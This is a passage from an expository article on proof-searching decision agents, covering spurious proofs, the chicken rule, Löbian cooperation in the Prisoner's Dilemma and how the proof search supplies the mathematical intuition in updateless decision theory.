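Slepnev lets Q go through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, and return that proof. X mentions Q and Q mentions X, but the quining technique takes care of this. The argument then runs:

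1. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. The agent checks the proof, which is valid, and returns 1.
3. utility() returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
4. So if X is provable, then X. PA can prove this from the code of the three programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Q therefore does find a proof, and the agent takes the five.

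The proof is valid, and the agent has checked it correctly. X is also true, although its second half is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Slepnev concludes that valid arguments "can make the agent choose arbitrary actions", so it isn't enough for a proof searcher to return only valid proofs.

The supplier can mislead the agent only about the action it doesn't choose. If X included the claim that action 1 yields 6, step 3 would fail, because the agent would return 1 and receive 5. No evidence against a false claim about the other action ever appears, because the agent never takes that action.

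In the comments, Nesov attributed the danger to two features: Q rejects genuine arguments until it finds the one it is looking for, and the agent acts on whatever Q returns. An ordinary searcher would accept any proof that some action is best, including the genuine proof for the ten. Because Q rejects all the others, PA can prove what Q will return if X is provable, as step 1 requires.

Q is as slow as the agent's own exhaustive search. Slepnev wondered whether a supplier could construct the proof of X directly, by following the steps of Löb's theorem, but his own attempts had failed. Another commenter on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* asked whether utility() could be written so that an agent doing its own search, shortest proofs first, would find a particular spurious proof before any other. Slepnev didn't know. A reader proposed several such worlds, but the discussion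 didn't settle the question.

Slepnev built Q to mislead the agent, but he points out that a badly behaved searcher can also arise by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays out the ten:

```
def utility():
    if agent(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    long_calculation()
    return 10
```

A genuine proof that the ten is better has to follow the long calculation to its end, but the spurious proof that the five is better stays about as short as before because it doesn't use the last two lines. If a programmer, with no bad intent, makes the searcher start with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs, it will look at the five first and may return the spurious proof.

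If the last line returned 0 instead of 10, taking the five would be right, but the agent might still take it because of the spurious proof. So a good test result does not guarantee that the agent reasoned from a genuine proof.

### Searching past the spurious theorem

The simplest remedy is to search all proofs up to length N. Even if the agent's list then contains "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 0", it also contains "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 10", and the agent gets at least the largest number on its list. In Slepnev's words, the genuine proofs "kill" the spurious ones. But someone must choose N in advance, and it must exceed the length of the genuine proofs. If we add the long calculation to utility(), an N that was large enough may become too small. The agent then finds only the theorem about the five, and takes the five.

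*A model of UDT without proof limits* replaces N with a bound that the agent computes. The agent first finds a theorem for every action. If the longest proof it used has length L, it then searches proofs of up to 10^L symbols for one showing that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it acts on its best theorem.

In the five-and-ten problem, this works as follows:

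1. Suppose the agent finds the spurious theorem that taking the ten yields 0. The proof has to state the theorem, so L is probably larger than the length of the code of utility().
2. A limit of 10^L is then more than enough to include the genuine proof that taking the ten yields 10.
3. Together, the two proofs show that agent() ≠ 2, and the combined proof is still shorter than 10^L.
4. The agent finds the combined proof and returns 2. PA has then proved something false.

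If PA is sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds only genuine theorems in this problem. Besides detecting spurious proofs, the check ensures that any proof of a spurious theorem about the ten is long, because a short one would lead the agent to take the ten. Without the check, such a theorem could have a short proof. Nesov described the agent as taking the first argument it meets and then defending it "against any close competition".

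The version without a fixed limit has three drawbacks:

- It fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev expected that someone could construct such a world, but he had not found one.
- The proof that the agent chooses well depends on how utility() is written, so it may not carry over to another program that returns the same value. Slepnev accepts this, since he doesn't want to treat all programs that return the same number as the same decision problem.
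- The search is even less practical than the original one, because 10^L is enormous even when L is small.

### The chicken rule

The growing bound is a limited form of the chicken rule, Nesov's instruction that the agent immediately take any action it can prove it won't take. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, evidently Nesov, dated the rule's explicit form to April 2011 and gave its wording as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev confirmed this account.

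Nesov compares the rule to the proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. A program can run the supposed predictor on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction. Similarly, an agent with the chicken rule takes any action that its proof system proves it won't take, so a sound proof system never proves this about any action.

With an oracle for provability, the rule has no limit on proof length. Slepnev's argument, applied to the five-and-ten problem, is that PA proves from the code of utility() alone that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, and proves no other value for either action. If PA also proved that action 2 yields 0, it could combine the two results for action 2 to prove that agent() ≠ 2. The chicken rule would then make the agent do something PA had proved it would not do, which is impossible if PA is sound. A comment on *Controlling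 Constant Programs* gives the same reasoning for two rival values of 1,000 and 2,000.

No computer can implement the oracle, but Slepnev valued the model because it gives "optimal" a clear meaning in a deterministic world. If PA proves that an action is best, the agent takes it, however long the proof is.

Nesov also describes a version that needs no oracle. Suppose we know that the genuine proofs have at most L symbols. If a spurious proof of at most L symbols gave an action a different utility, the two proofs together would prove, in little more than 2L symbols, that the agent doesn't take that action. So the agent checks all proofs up to a limit M, slightly above 2L, and takes any action that one of them rules out. If PA is sound, every theorem that the agent finds among proofs of up to L symbols is genuine, including the theorems about actions it doesn't take. The plain search up to N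 doesn't guarantee this for proofs close to its limit.

The drawback is that the programmer must know L. A commenter objected that M is part of the agent's code, so raising M might lengthen the proofs about the agent and increase L. Nesov agreed that this was possible in general. But in Newcomb's problem, the genuine proofs don't involve analyzing how the agent works, so M hardly affects them.

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying even with an oracle, because the agent appears to sabotage its self-knowledge. He adds that an agent that can edit its own code might delete the rule, and that the rule doesn't extend easily to agents that use probabilities.

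### Which search orders always work

Benson-Tilsen's main result suggests that agents like his can't avoid this kind of failure. In his model, the programmer can choose only the order in which the agent tries utilities for each action, and an order that works in one world may fail in another. For example, an agent that starts at 0 for action 1 and at 10 for action 2 succeeds in the five-and-ten problem. If the two notes are swapped, so that action 1 pays 10, the same agent takes action 2 and receives 5.

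The strategy that always works is to start with the best possible outcome for every action. Suppose the agent starts with an infinite reward, which no action can yield. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that this action yields infinity. The agent would record that number and take an action for which it had recorded infinity. PA would then have proved that the action taken yields an infinite reward, which is false. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent avoids an action, and all the recorded numbers are genuine. This has the same effect as the chicken rule without a separate step. Soares and Fallenstein's rule follows the same strategy, checking the best outcome for all actions before any other.

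To show that nothing else always works, suppose the lowest starting value of any action is below some possible outcome y. If another action yields y, the agent never takes the action with the low start, even if that action yields far more than y. This argument needs an outcome better than y, so it leaves a small exception when there are finitely many outcomes. For example, if the outcomes are 0, 5 and 10 and ties go to action 2, an agent that starts action 1 at 10 and action 2 at 5 also always chooses well. Even then, the search must start every action at the best or second-best outcome.

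The result covers agents that have an oracle and record one theorem per action. It assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA can prove each action's true consequence. It doesn't apply to the exhaustive search up to N, which keeps every theorem it finds. Benson-Tilsen calls the result "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

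All these remedies would be unnecessary if an agent could recognize a spurious theorem directly. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested classifying a theorem as spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise or to prove its conclusion without using the premise. Slepnev replied that others had already proposed this test, and that he could make it fail by changing the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others.

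A different kind of counterexample comes from *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. In its world, action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is presumably consistent, it seems that action 1 would pay 10. But PA has a short proof that it pays 0:

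1. Assume that agent() = 1. By the agent's rule, PA proves that action 1 yields 10.
2. The agent acted because of a proof, and PA can check that proof. So PA also proves that agent() = 1, and hence that utility() = 10.
3. utility() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so utility() = 0.

This proof doesn't refute its premise, and PA can't prove that agent() ≠ 1. If it could, it would also prove that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would take action 1. So a consequence can have a short proof and a premise that PA can't refute, and still seem wrong. Benson-Tilsen's model excludes this world, because PA can't prove that action 1 yields 10. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5.

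## Which worlds the agent handles

In most of the worlds so far, the genuine proofs only trace the code of utility() for each action in turn. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* therefore wondered whether the construction was less interesting than it first appeared. If the result depends only on the number that agent() returns, the agent seems to need no logic, because it can replace the calls to itself with each possible constant and pick the best one.

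Slepnev granted much of this. When another reader asked what his algorithm adds if the calls to agent() are easy to identify, he answered, "Admittedly, not much." Substitution is the better method for such worlds. It runs utility() only once per action, and spurious proofs can't affect its choice because it doesn't use implications. In the five-and-ten problem, it gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, so it takes the ten.

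### A world with no call to replace

Substitution works only if the agent knows where its decision enters the world. Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, with agent2() as the predictor, has one call to agent() by name and one disguised copy, and substitution goes wrong there. In the comments on Slepnev's post, Nesov went further and took out the agent's name altogether:

```
def utility():
    box1 = 1000
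    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent1() == 2 else 0)
```

Here agent1() makes the real choice and agent2() makes the prediction, while the agent knows its own code as a third program, agent(). The three programs could be translations of one algorithm into different programming languages. Substitution fails because utility() contains no calls to agent() to replace, and running utility() unchanged would never end.

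The proof search still works, with one extra step:

1. PA proves that agent1() = agent() and agent2() = agent().
2. Assume that agent() = 1. Then the other two programs also return 1, so the closed box is full and utility() = 1,000,000.
3. Assume that agent() = 2. Then the other two programs also return 2, so the closed box is empty and utility() = 1,000.

The agent ends up with the same two theorems as before and returns 1.

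The proof of step 1 can't depend on finding what the programs return, because PA has no proof much shorter than N that agent() returns 1. It has to compare the programs themselves. If they differ only in the names of their variables, for example, PA can prove by induction that they hold the same data at every stage of their runs. The length of such a proof depends on the program texts and hardly at all on N. If two programs return the same number for unrelated reasons, there may be no short proof that they agree. The agent then probably finds no theorem about either action and returns its default.

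Substitution is even more tempting when the world takes the agent's action as an input. *Controlling Constant Programs* gives a version of Newcomb's problem, world3(action), that calls agent2() for the prediction and uses its parameter for the choice. Substituting 1 and 2 for the parameter repeats the earlier mistake. Nesov recommends replacing the parameter with agent(), ignoring where the replacement was made, and working out every dependence again from the code.

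Benson-Tilsen considers a related shortcut in which the agent proves statements about every possible program instead of its own code, such as "if a program returns a in this world, it receives u". He grants that this would evaluate the actions correctly in the worlds he studies. It would also avoid the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, because a statement about every program can't be true merely because one program doesn't take the action. He keeps the agent's own code in the statements because he wants to understand agents that can recognize other copies of themselves by deduction. The agent can't deduce from a statement about an arbitrary program in its place that agent2() will change its answer too.

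### Fair problems

The same commenter distinguished three ways a world might respond to an agent. It could examine the agent's code and the intermediate steps of its run. It could look only at a sheet of paper on which the agent has written a number, but analyze the handwriting. Or it could respond only to the number. Slepnev's algorithm is for worlds of the third kind.

He called these problems "fair". Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor's decision depends only on the action, not on the reasoning that led to it. Slepnev called the idea only "semi-worked-out", but Benson-Tilsen gives an exact definition under the name "behavioral". A universe U is behavioral if, for all agents A and B, whenever A and B take the same action in U, U returns the same utility for both. To apply this definition, we have to know which part of the world to swap when we exchange A for B. Slepnev told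 a reader who wanted to compare agents that agent() can't tell where the world ends and the agent begins, but we can.

Without fairness, no agent can do well everywhere. Take any program A and build this world:

```
def utility():
    if text_of(agent) == text_of(A):
        return 0
    return 100
```

A gets 0 in this world whatever it returns. A copy of A with one extra space in its text takes the same action and gets 100. We can build such a world for every program, so every program gets the worst result in some world where almost all others get the best.

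Worlds that count the agent's steps cause the same trouble. Suppose one world gives 100 if agent() stops within a million steps and 0 otherwise, and another does the reverse. Every program gets 0 in one of the two. A proof search with a large N gets 0 in the first world, where a program that immediately returns 1 gets 100.

Slepnev conceded that "all bets are off" in such worlds, but said the useful question was how far one could relax the restrictions on the world and still hope for a general solution. Even in a fair world, his agent needs short proofs about what each action leads to, and these can be hard to find when the world contains another reasoning program.

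### Opponents that are not copies

The agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Against an opponent that ignores it, the agent defects, as a player who maximizes utility should. If the opponent always defects, the agent proves that cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. If the opponent always cooperates, it proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3.

The agent runs into difficulty when its opponent also reasons about it but isn't a copy. A slight change in the payoffs is enough to create such an opponent. If the second player gets 2.5 for mutual cooperation instead of 2, the players maximize different numbers, so their searches produce different lists of theorems, and a proof can no longer match the two programs step by step. Slepnev wrote that, as far as he could see, this "breaks everything".

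A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* suggested using a single program for all players, with the world passing in the player number. Nesov replied that it didn't seem natural to model different players with one program. Even with a single program, agent(1) and agent(2) would be different computations, and PA would still need to prove a link between them.

The obvious way to prove this link with Löb's theorem fails. Let E be the statement that agent1() cooperates if and only if agent2() does. If PA could prove that both agents cooperate whenever E is provable, then by Löb's theorem E would be provable, and both would cooperate. But to prove that both cooperate whenever E is provable, we would have to rule out that the search also finds a theorem with a higher payoff for defecting, and this is also why the agent can't predict itself. As a commenter in the thread pointed out, in a successful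 argument of this kind we only need to know that some proof exists, but here we also need to know that no proof of another kind exists.

Without a proof of E, neither agent can work out what the other will do in response to its choice, so each probably has an empty list and returns its default. Whether they defect then depends on the default the programmer chose.

Slepnev thought the obstacle was more general than one missing proof. If a program maximized its own utility in every game and also cooperated with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, we could let it play any game against itself and call the result the fair outcome. That would solve every bargaining problem, including those in which the players can't pay each other. He judged from the literature that such a solution was extremely unlikely to exist.

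He illustrated the conflict with a game about dividing 10 dollars. Each player sees the other's code and names a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The kind of program we want would ask for 5 against itself. Against a program that always returns 9, the best it can do is ask for 1. So the program isn't a best reply to itself, because a player who knows that the other will use it does better by submitting "return 9".

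His correspondent wasn't convinced that this was a defect. If somebody left the "return 9" program there after working out how the agent would behave, the agent's choice influences whether the program is there, and the agent should take that into account. If nobody did, refusing to take 1 gains nothing. The correspondent admitted that he couldn't formalize this argument. Slepnev later returned to the thread with a 1953 paper by the mathematician John Nash that seemed to give a unique fair solution for two-person games. He had tried and failed to turn it into a form of utility maximization.

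### An agent that can predict its predictor

Extra computing power can also hurt the agent. This problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", comes from Gary Drescher, and Slepnev published a formal model in 2011. In a simple version, the predictor searches all proofs of up to M symbols for one that agent() = 1, and fills the closed box if it finds one. The agent's bound N is so much larger than M that the agent's search includes a complete record of the predictor's run.

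```
def utility():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent therefore proves what predictor() returns, and its theorems depend on the answer:

| predictor() returns | agent() = 1 implies | agent() = 2 implies | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | utility() = 1,000,000 | utility() = 1,001,000 | 2 |
| 2 | utility() = 0 | utility() = 1,000 | 2 |

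Either way the agent takes both boxes. If PA is sound, the predictor can't have proved that agent() = 1, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets 1,000. A program that returns 1 without searching for proofs gets the million, since the predictor can easily prove that it returns 1.

This world isn't fair, because two programs that both return 1 can get different results if one of them does so only after a computation that the predictor can't follow. The problem is still more reasonable than a world that punishes a particular source code, because predictors with limited resources are common.

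Nesov hoped that the diagonal method, which the chicken rule also uses, could help. The agent would be unable to prove what the predictor does, but could still prove that the predictor expects one box if the agent takes one box. Wei Dai objected that an agent that goes through all proofs up to a given length must find the record of the predictor's run, if that record is short enough. Nesov's plan seems to require an agent that stops searching before it finds that record.

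*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that the outcome depends on the predictor's resources and on the theories used. It involves two theories: PA, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. If ZFC has a short proof that a program stops within N steps, it also has a short proof of this lemma:

**The program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1.**

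One direction holds because PA is sound, and the other because PA can prove the result of any finished run.

In the successful case, the predictor searches PA proofs of any length until it finds one that settles the agent's action. The agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, starting with the best outcome. By the lemma, ZFC proves that the predictor will be right, so the agent finds a proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000. It finds no proof of a better outcome, so it returns 1 and gets the million. This world is fair, since PA proves the action of every program that stops. The agent needs ZFC because PA has no short proof that the predictor is right. By Löb's theorem, such a proof would lead to a short proof of what the agent does.

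In the other case, the theories change places. The predictor searches proofs in ZFC of up to N symbols, and the agent searches all proofs in PA, again starting with the best outcome. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes:

1. Suppose the predictor expects one box. Its run is finite, so PA proves this, and therefore proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The agent takes both.
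2. Suppose the predictor expects both boxes. PA proves this too, so it proves that taking both yields 1,000. It proves nothing better, and the agent takes both.

The predictor finds this proof and leaves the closed box empty. A commenter argued that taking both boxes might be right here, because the agent's theory can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. But he still worried that Peano arithmetic proves that taking one box yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000.

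Dai had found the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a collection of his old emails, agent A has 10^100 steps to decide and agent B has vastly more. B will probably simulate A, learn its choice, and defect. In another of his examples, a predictor puts a million dollars in each of a million boxes except the one it expects the player to choose, so the player gains by being hard to predict. Dai concluded that the environment can't always be written as a function of the agent's strategy, since other properties of the agent's computation may matter as much as its output.

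Dai's proposed repair, UDT2, chooses which program to turn into and when, instead of choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could turn into a program that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn into that same program before a deadline. B then gains by turning into it too, even if B has already worked out what A will do. Dai left the details open and was not very happy with the idea when he reposted the emails.

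### Cooperation without maximizing utility

Programs that don't maximize utility can cooperate more easily. The simplest, known as CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out, it refuses to cooperate with an equivalent program that uses different formatting. FairBot avoids this by asking what the opponent does:

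```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(fairbot) = C"):
        return C
    return D
```

Mihály Bárász and five co-authors proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so S is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S. The step that failed for Slepnev's agent works here because FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, whatever else PA proves. FairBot's rule doesn't depend on payoffs, so the result also holds when they are unequal. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

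This version searches proofs of any length and may never stop. Critch's bounded version examines only proofs of up to k symbols, so it always stops. Two copies of the bounded version cooperate if k is large enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 where defecting would give it 3. In the 2010 thread, a suggestion by Nesov led to a rule that seemed to avoid this loss: cooperate upon finding proofs that cooperating yields a and defecting yields b, with a greater than b, and otherwise defect. Slepnev expected this to work against a near-copy "for the usual Löbian reasons", since only the existence of proofs matters. Another participant claimed that the rule would also defect against programs that always cooperate or always defect, and Slepnev was impressed. But the claim overlooks spurious proofs. Against a program that always cooperates:

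1. Suppose PA has a short proof that the agent cooperates. By the principle of explosion, PA then proves that defecting yields 0.
2. PA also proves that cooperating yields 2, which is true.
3. The agent finds both theorems and cooperates.
4. So if "the agent cooperates" has a short proof, it is true. With a large enough bound, Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it provable, and the agent cooperates.

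Against a program that always defects, the same argument with −1 in place of 0 makes the agent cooperate and get nothing, unless the rule ignores payoffs that never occur in the game. The formula agents also cooperate only because they prove that cooperating is better, but they have the chicken rule as a safeguard.

Cooperating programs have one advantage over utility maximizers. Duclaux and colleagues use the term "program equilibrium", introduced by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, for a pair of programs that are best replies to each other. Two copies of DupocBot, which defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, form such a pair. If another program replaces one copy and the remaining DupocBot proves that the newcomer cooperates, the newcomer gets only the payoff for mutual cooperation. Otherwise DupocBot defects, and the newcomer gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. The utility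 maximizer lacked this property in the game about 10 dollars.

It isn't always obvious what such programs do against each other. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, and its game against DupocBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it with what they call a transposition argument. Symmetry suggests the answer. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. If both have the same limit and the proof system treats them alike, swapping the two programs and the two actions turns each search into the other, so both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, since DupocBot would then have a proof that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot defects. Both therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, as the utility maximizers do when they lack a proof of E. DupocBot defects and CupodBot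 cooperates.

Some researchers replace proofs with simulation. Levine describes programs that usually run the opponent's code and respond to the result, but with some small probability act without simulating, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than arguments from Löb's theorem. For proof-based programs, Levine lists as an open problem how large k must be before two copies cooperate, and whether that k grows only polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions. He suggests starting with a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k that works for particular programs.

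Duclaux and colleagues also drop the assumption that programs can read each other's code in full. Each program in their model receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A map from opponents to distributions determines how much a program can learn. If the map always puts probability 1 on the true opponent, the result is the usual game between programs that read each other's code. If it gives the same distribution for every opponent, each player in effect chooses an action in the original game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged under replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more become more common.

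## How the proof search fills the gap in updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory, proposed by Dai, requires working out what follows from each of an agent's actions, but it includes no method for doing so. In a fair world with short proofs, the agent does this by searching for proofs.

### Dai's algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. Running S won't help, because the question is what S should be.

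Suppose a program P calls a subroutine S on input X. If S returns Y instead of some other string Z, then P receives Y, and anyone who knows P's code can trace how this changes the rest of its run. Dai calls these changes the computational consequences of Y. His term "logical consequences" covers a wider class, which includes effects on programs that never call S. Such a program may call another subroutine that always returns the same output as S, one that returns only the first bit of that output, or one that matches S on some inputs but not others.

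To bring in the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. The AI may not know which program that is, so the programmer gives it a list P1, P2, ... of programs to care about. The programmer also gives it a utility function U on sequences ⟨E1, E2, ...⟩, where E1 is an execution history of P1 (a record of how it runs), E2 is an execution history of P2, and so on. When S receives X, it does the following:

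1. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution over the sequences of histories. The distribution gives the likelihood of each sequence if S returns Y on input X.
2. For each Y, it multiplies the probability of each sequence by the utility of that sequence and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of Y.
3. It returns the Y with the largest sum.

The gap is in step 1. A reasoner can have the complete code of P1 and still not know how P1 will run, since it can't work out everything that follows from the code. This is logical uncertainty, which is doubt about a question that logic alone settles, such as the trillionth digit of π. Dai wrote, "How to handle logical/mathematical uncertainty is an open problem," so he assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition" that somehow produces the probabilities. He also called expected utility a temporary placeholder, because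 it might not be the right way to handle this uncertainty.

Another open problem Dai named is how to translate someone's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The proof search does not address this problem, because the programmer has to supply utility().

### McAllister's formal version

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the algorithm with almost all the motivation removed. Dai now calls this version UDT1. To specify a UDT1 algorithm, one has to give:

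- a set of possible inputs X and a set of possible outputs Y
- for each program, the set of histories it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know
- a utility function U, which assigns a number to each sequence of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, ...⟩
- a function M(X, Y, E), which is the mathematical intuition

M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. No value of M may be negative, and for each X and Y the values must add up to 1:

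**Σ M(X, Y, E) = 1, summing over all E.**

The expected utility of Y on input X is then

**EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summing over all E,**

and the algorithm returns the Y for which this is largest.

The definition doesn't tie M to the code of the programs. Any function that meets the two conditions counts as a mathematical intuition, so the formalism includes foolish agents as well as sensible ones.

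### The search as a mathematical intuition

The proof-searching agent fits most of this scheme if we simplify a few of its parts:

| UDT1 | Proof-searching agent |
|---|---|
| source code S | the text of agent(), which it reconstructs |
| input X | none |
| output Y | the action a |
| programs P1, P2, ... | one program, utility() |
| sequence of histories E | the number u that utility() returns |
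| utility U(E) | u itself |
| M(X, Y, E) | 1 if the search finds "agent() = a implies utility() = u", and 0 if it doesn't |

With no input, we can write M(a, u) for the last row.

Replacing histories with numbers doesn't change the expected utilities, even though many histories of a program may have the same utility. If M(a, u) is the total probability of all the histories with utility u, then summing M(a, u) · u over the possible values of u gives the same result as summing M(X, Y, E) · U(E) over the histories.

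The replacement also makes the agent's task easier. A complete history of utility() for an action the agent doesn't take would have to contain a finished run of agent() that ends in that action, and no such run exists. The proofs for Newcomb's problem avoid this difficulty because they never have to describe the run.

If the search finds exactly one theorem for each action, each action's expected utility is the u in its theorem multiplied by 1. Choosing the largest expected utility then means choosing the action whose theorem gives the largest u, which is the exhaustive rule. The agent doesn't have to average over things it is unsure of, so it doesn't depend on Dai's placeholder.

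### Newcomb's problem in both notations

In Dai's notation, Newcomb's problem has one program, an empty input, and the outputs 1 (take the closed box) and 2 (take both). We can distinguish four histories by what the two calls to the agent return. The last two columns give the mathematical intuition that Slepnev's agent in effect has:

| Prediction | Choice | U(E) | M for output 1 | M for output 2 |
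|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Each column of M adds up to 1. Output 1's expected utility is 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 and output 2's is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000, so the algorithm returns 1.

In the notation of the proof search, the same calculation is a list of two theorems:

- agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1,000,000, so M(1, 1000000) = 1
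- agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000, so M(2, 1000) = 1

The agent picks the larger number and returns 1.

A different M can make the agent take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. Suppose M assigns probability p to a prediction of 1 whatever the agent does. For output 1, it assigns p to the first row and 1 − p to the third. For output 2, it assigns p to the second row and 1 − p to the fourth. Both columns still add up to 1, so this is a legitimate UDT1 algorithm.

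So UDT1 doesn't solve Newcomb's problem until someone supplies the right M. When McAllister wrote down a suitable M by hand for another problem, Nesov objected that with a free choice of M, one can "prove" that an agent does well in any given situation, or that it makes the worst possible choice. The proof search removes this freedom by using one fixed procedure to compute M from the code of each world.

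### Where the fit fails

If the search finds no theorem about an action, M is 0 for every utility, so its values add up to 0 instead of 1. The formula would give the action an expected utility of 0, whereas the exhaustive rule leaves it out of the comparison. Neither treatment makes M a probability distribution, so M is undefined for that action.

A larger N doesn't always help. Slepnev gave an example in the discussion of his post *Another attempt to explain UDT*, written under his forum name, cousin_it (2010). Action A pays 5 dollars and action B pays 10. Either way, the agent receives 1 dollar more if anyone ever proves PA inconsistent. No program that is sure to stop can compute this payoff, but a few axioms can define it. If PA is consistent, the extra dollar never comes, but PA can't prove this. So tracing the definition doesn't lead to a proof that A yields exactly 5 or that B yields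 exactly 10, although B is plainly better.

Nesov's answer was that the agent should also accept more general theorems. PA proves that A leads to 5 or 6 and that B leads to 10 or 11. In terms of M, the first theorem means that M(A, 5) and M(A, 6) add up to 1, but it doesn't determine either value. The agent can still choose B, because B's worst result is better than A's best. An agent that searches for lower bounds, as proposed for real-valued utilities, would also choose B, since it would find that A yields at least 5 and B at least 10.

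Another commenter changed the payoffs so that this no longer works. A now pays 5 dollars, plus 6 if someone proves that P ≠ NP, a computer science conjecture that most experts believe. B pays 10 dollars, plus 5 if someone proves the opposite. The commenter thought A was probably the better choice. If we ignore the chance of a proof that P = NP, A is better when the probability of a proof that P ≠ NP is above 5/6. But the search would choose B, because the lower bounds are still 5 for A and 10 for B. To choose A, the agent would need a module that returns actual probabilities.

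The values of M can also add up to more than 1. If the search finds two theorems that give different utilities for the same action, M is 1 for both and the sum is 2. When PA is consistent, this can happen only for an action the agent doesn't take.

Suppose the list contains 5 and 7 for action 1, and 10 for action 2. The exhaustive rule picks action 2, because 10 is the largest number. McAllister's formula would add 5 and 7 and give action 1 a value of 12, which is higher than the utility in any theorem. We can repair M by setting M(a, u) to 1 only for the largest u that the search finds for a. The values of M for each action with a theorem then add up to 1, and maximizing expected utility gives the same choice as the exhaustive rule.

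If PA is sound, an agent with a halting oracle and the chicken rule never finds two utilities for one action, so it doesn't need the repair.

M can lead the agent to a bad choice even when each row adds up to 1. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that stops early may have M(1, 5) = 1 and M(2, 0) = 1. Both theorems are true, yet the agent takes the five instead of the ten. McAllister's conditions can't rule this out, since they concern only the form of M.

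### Counterfactual mugging

Newcomb's problem needs only one program and no input. Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, uses more of his scheme. Omega, a hypothetical being who predicts people accurately, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent must decide whether to pay after the coin has landed heads.

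Paying now brings the agent nothing, since the coin has already landed, but before the toss anyone would want to be the kind of agent that pays. According to LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, both causal and evidential decision theory refuse to pay after the toss, although both would see the value of agreeing if Omega asked beforehand. The article calls such conflicts between earlier and later preferences dynamic inconsistency, and presents UDT as a way to remove them.

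Dai writes the problem as a program P(coin), in which the agent starts with a balance of 100 dollars. The agent's utility is half the final balance after P("heads") plus half the final balance after P("tails"). Slepnev's agent expects a single program with a single result, so we can put both runs into one utility(), with 1 for paying and 2 for refusing:

```
def utility():
    heads = 100
    if agent("heads") == 1:
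        heads = heads - 100
    tails = 100
    if predictor() == 1:
        tails = tails + 10000
    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

The agent now takes an input, which the recursion theorem allows. On input "heads", it searches for theorems of the form "agent("heads") = a implies utility() = u". If predictor() simply calls agent("heads"), or if PA has a short proof that the two return the same value, the search finds a theorem for each action:

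| agent("heads") | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | utility() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pay) | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| 2 (refuse) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent pays.

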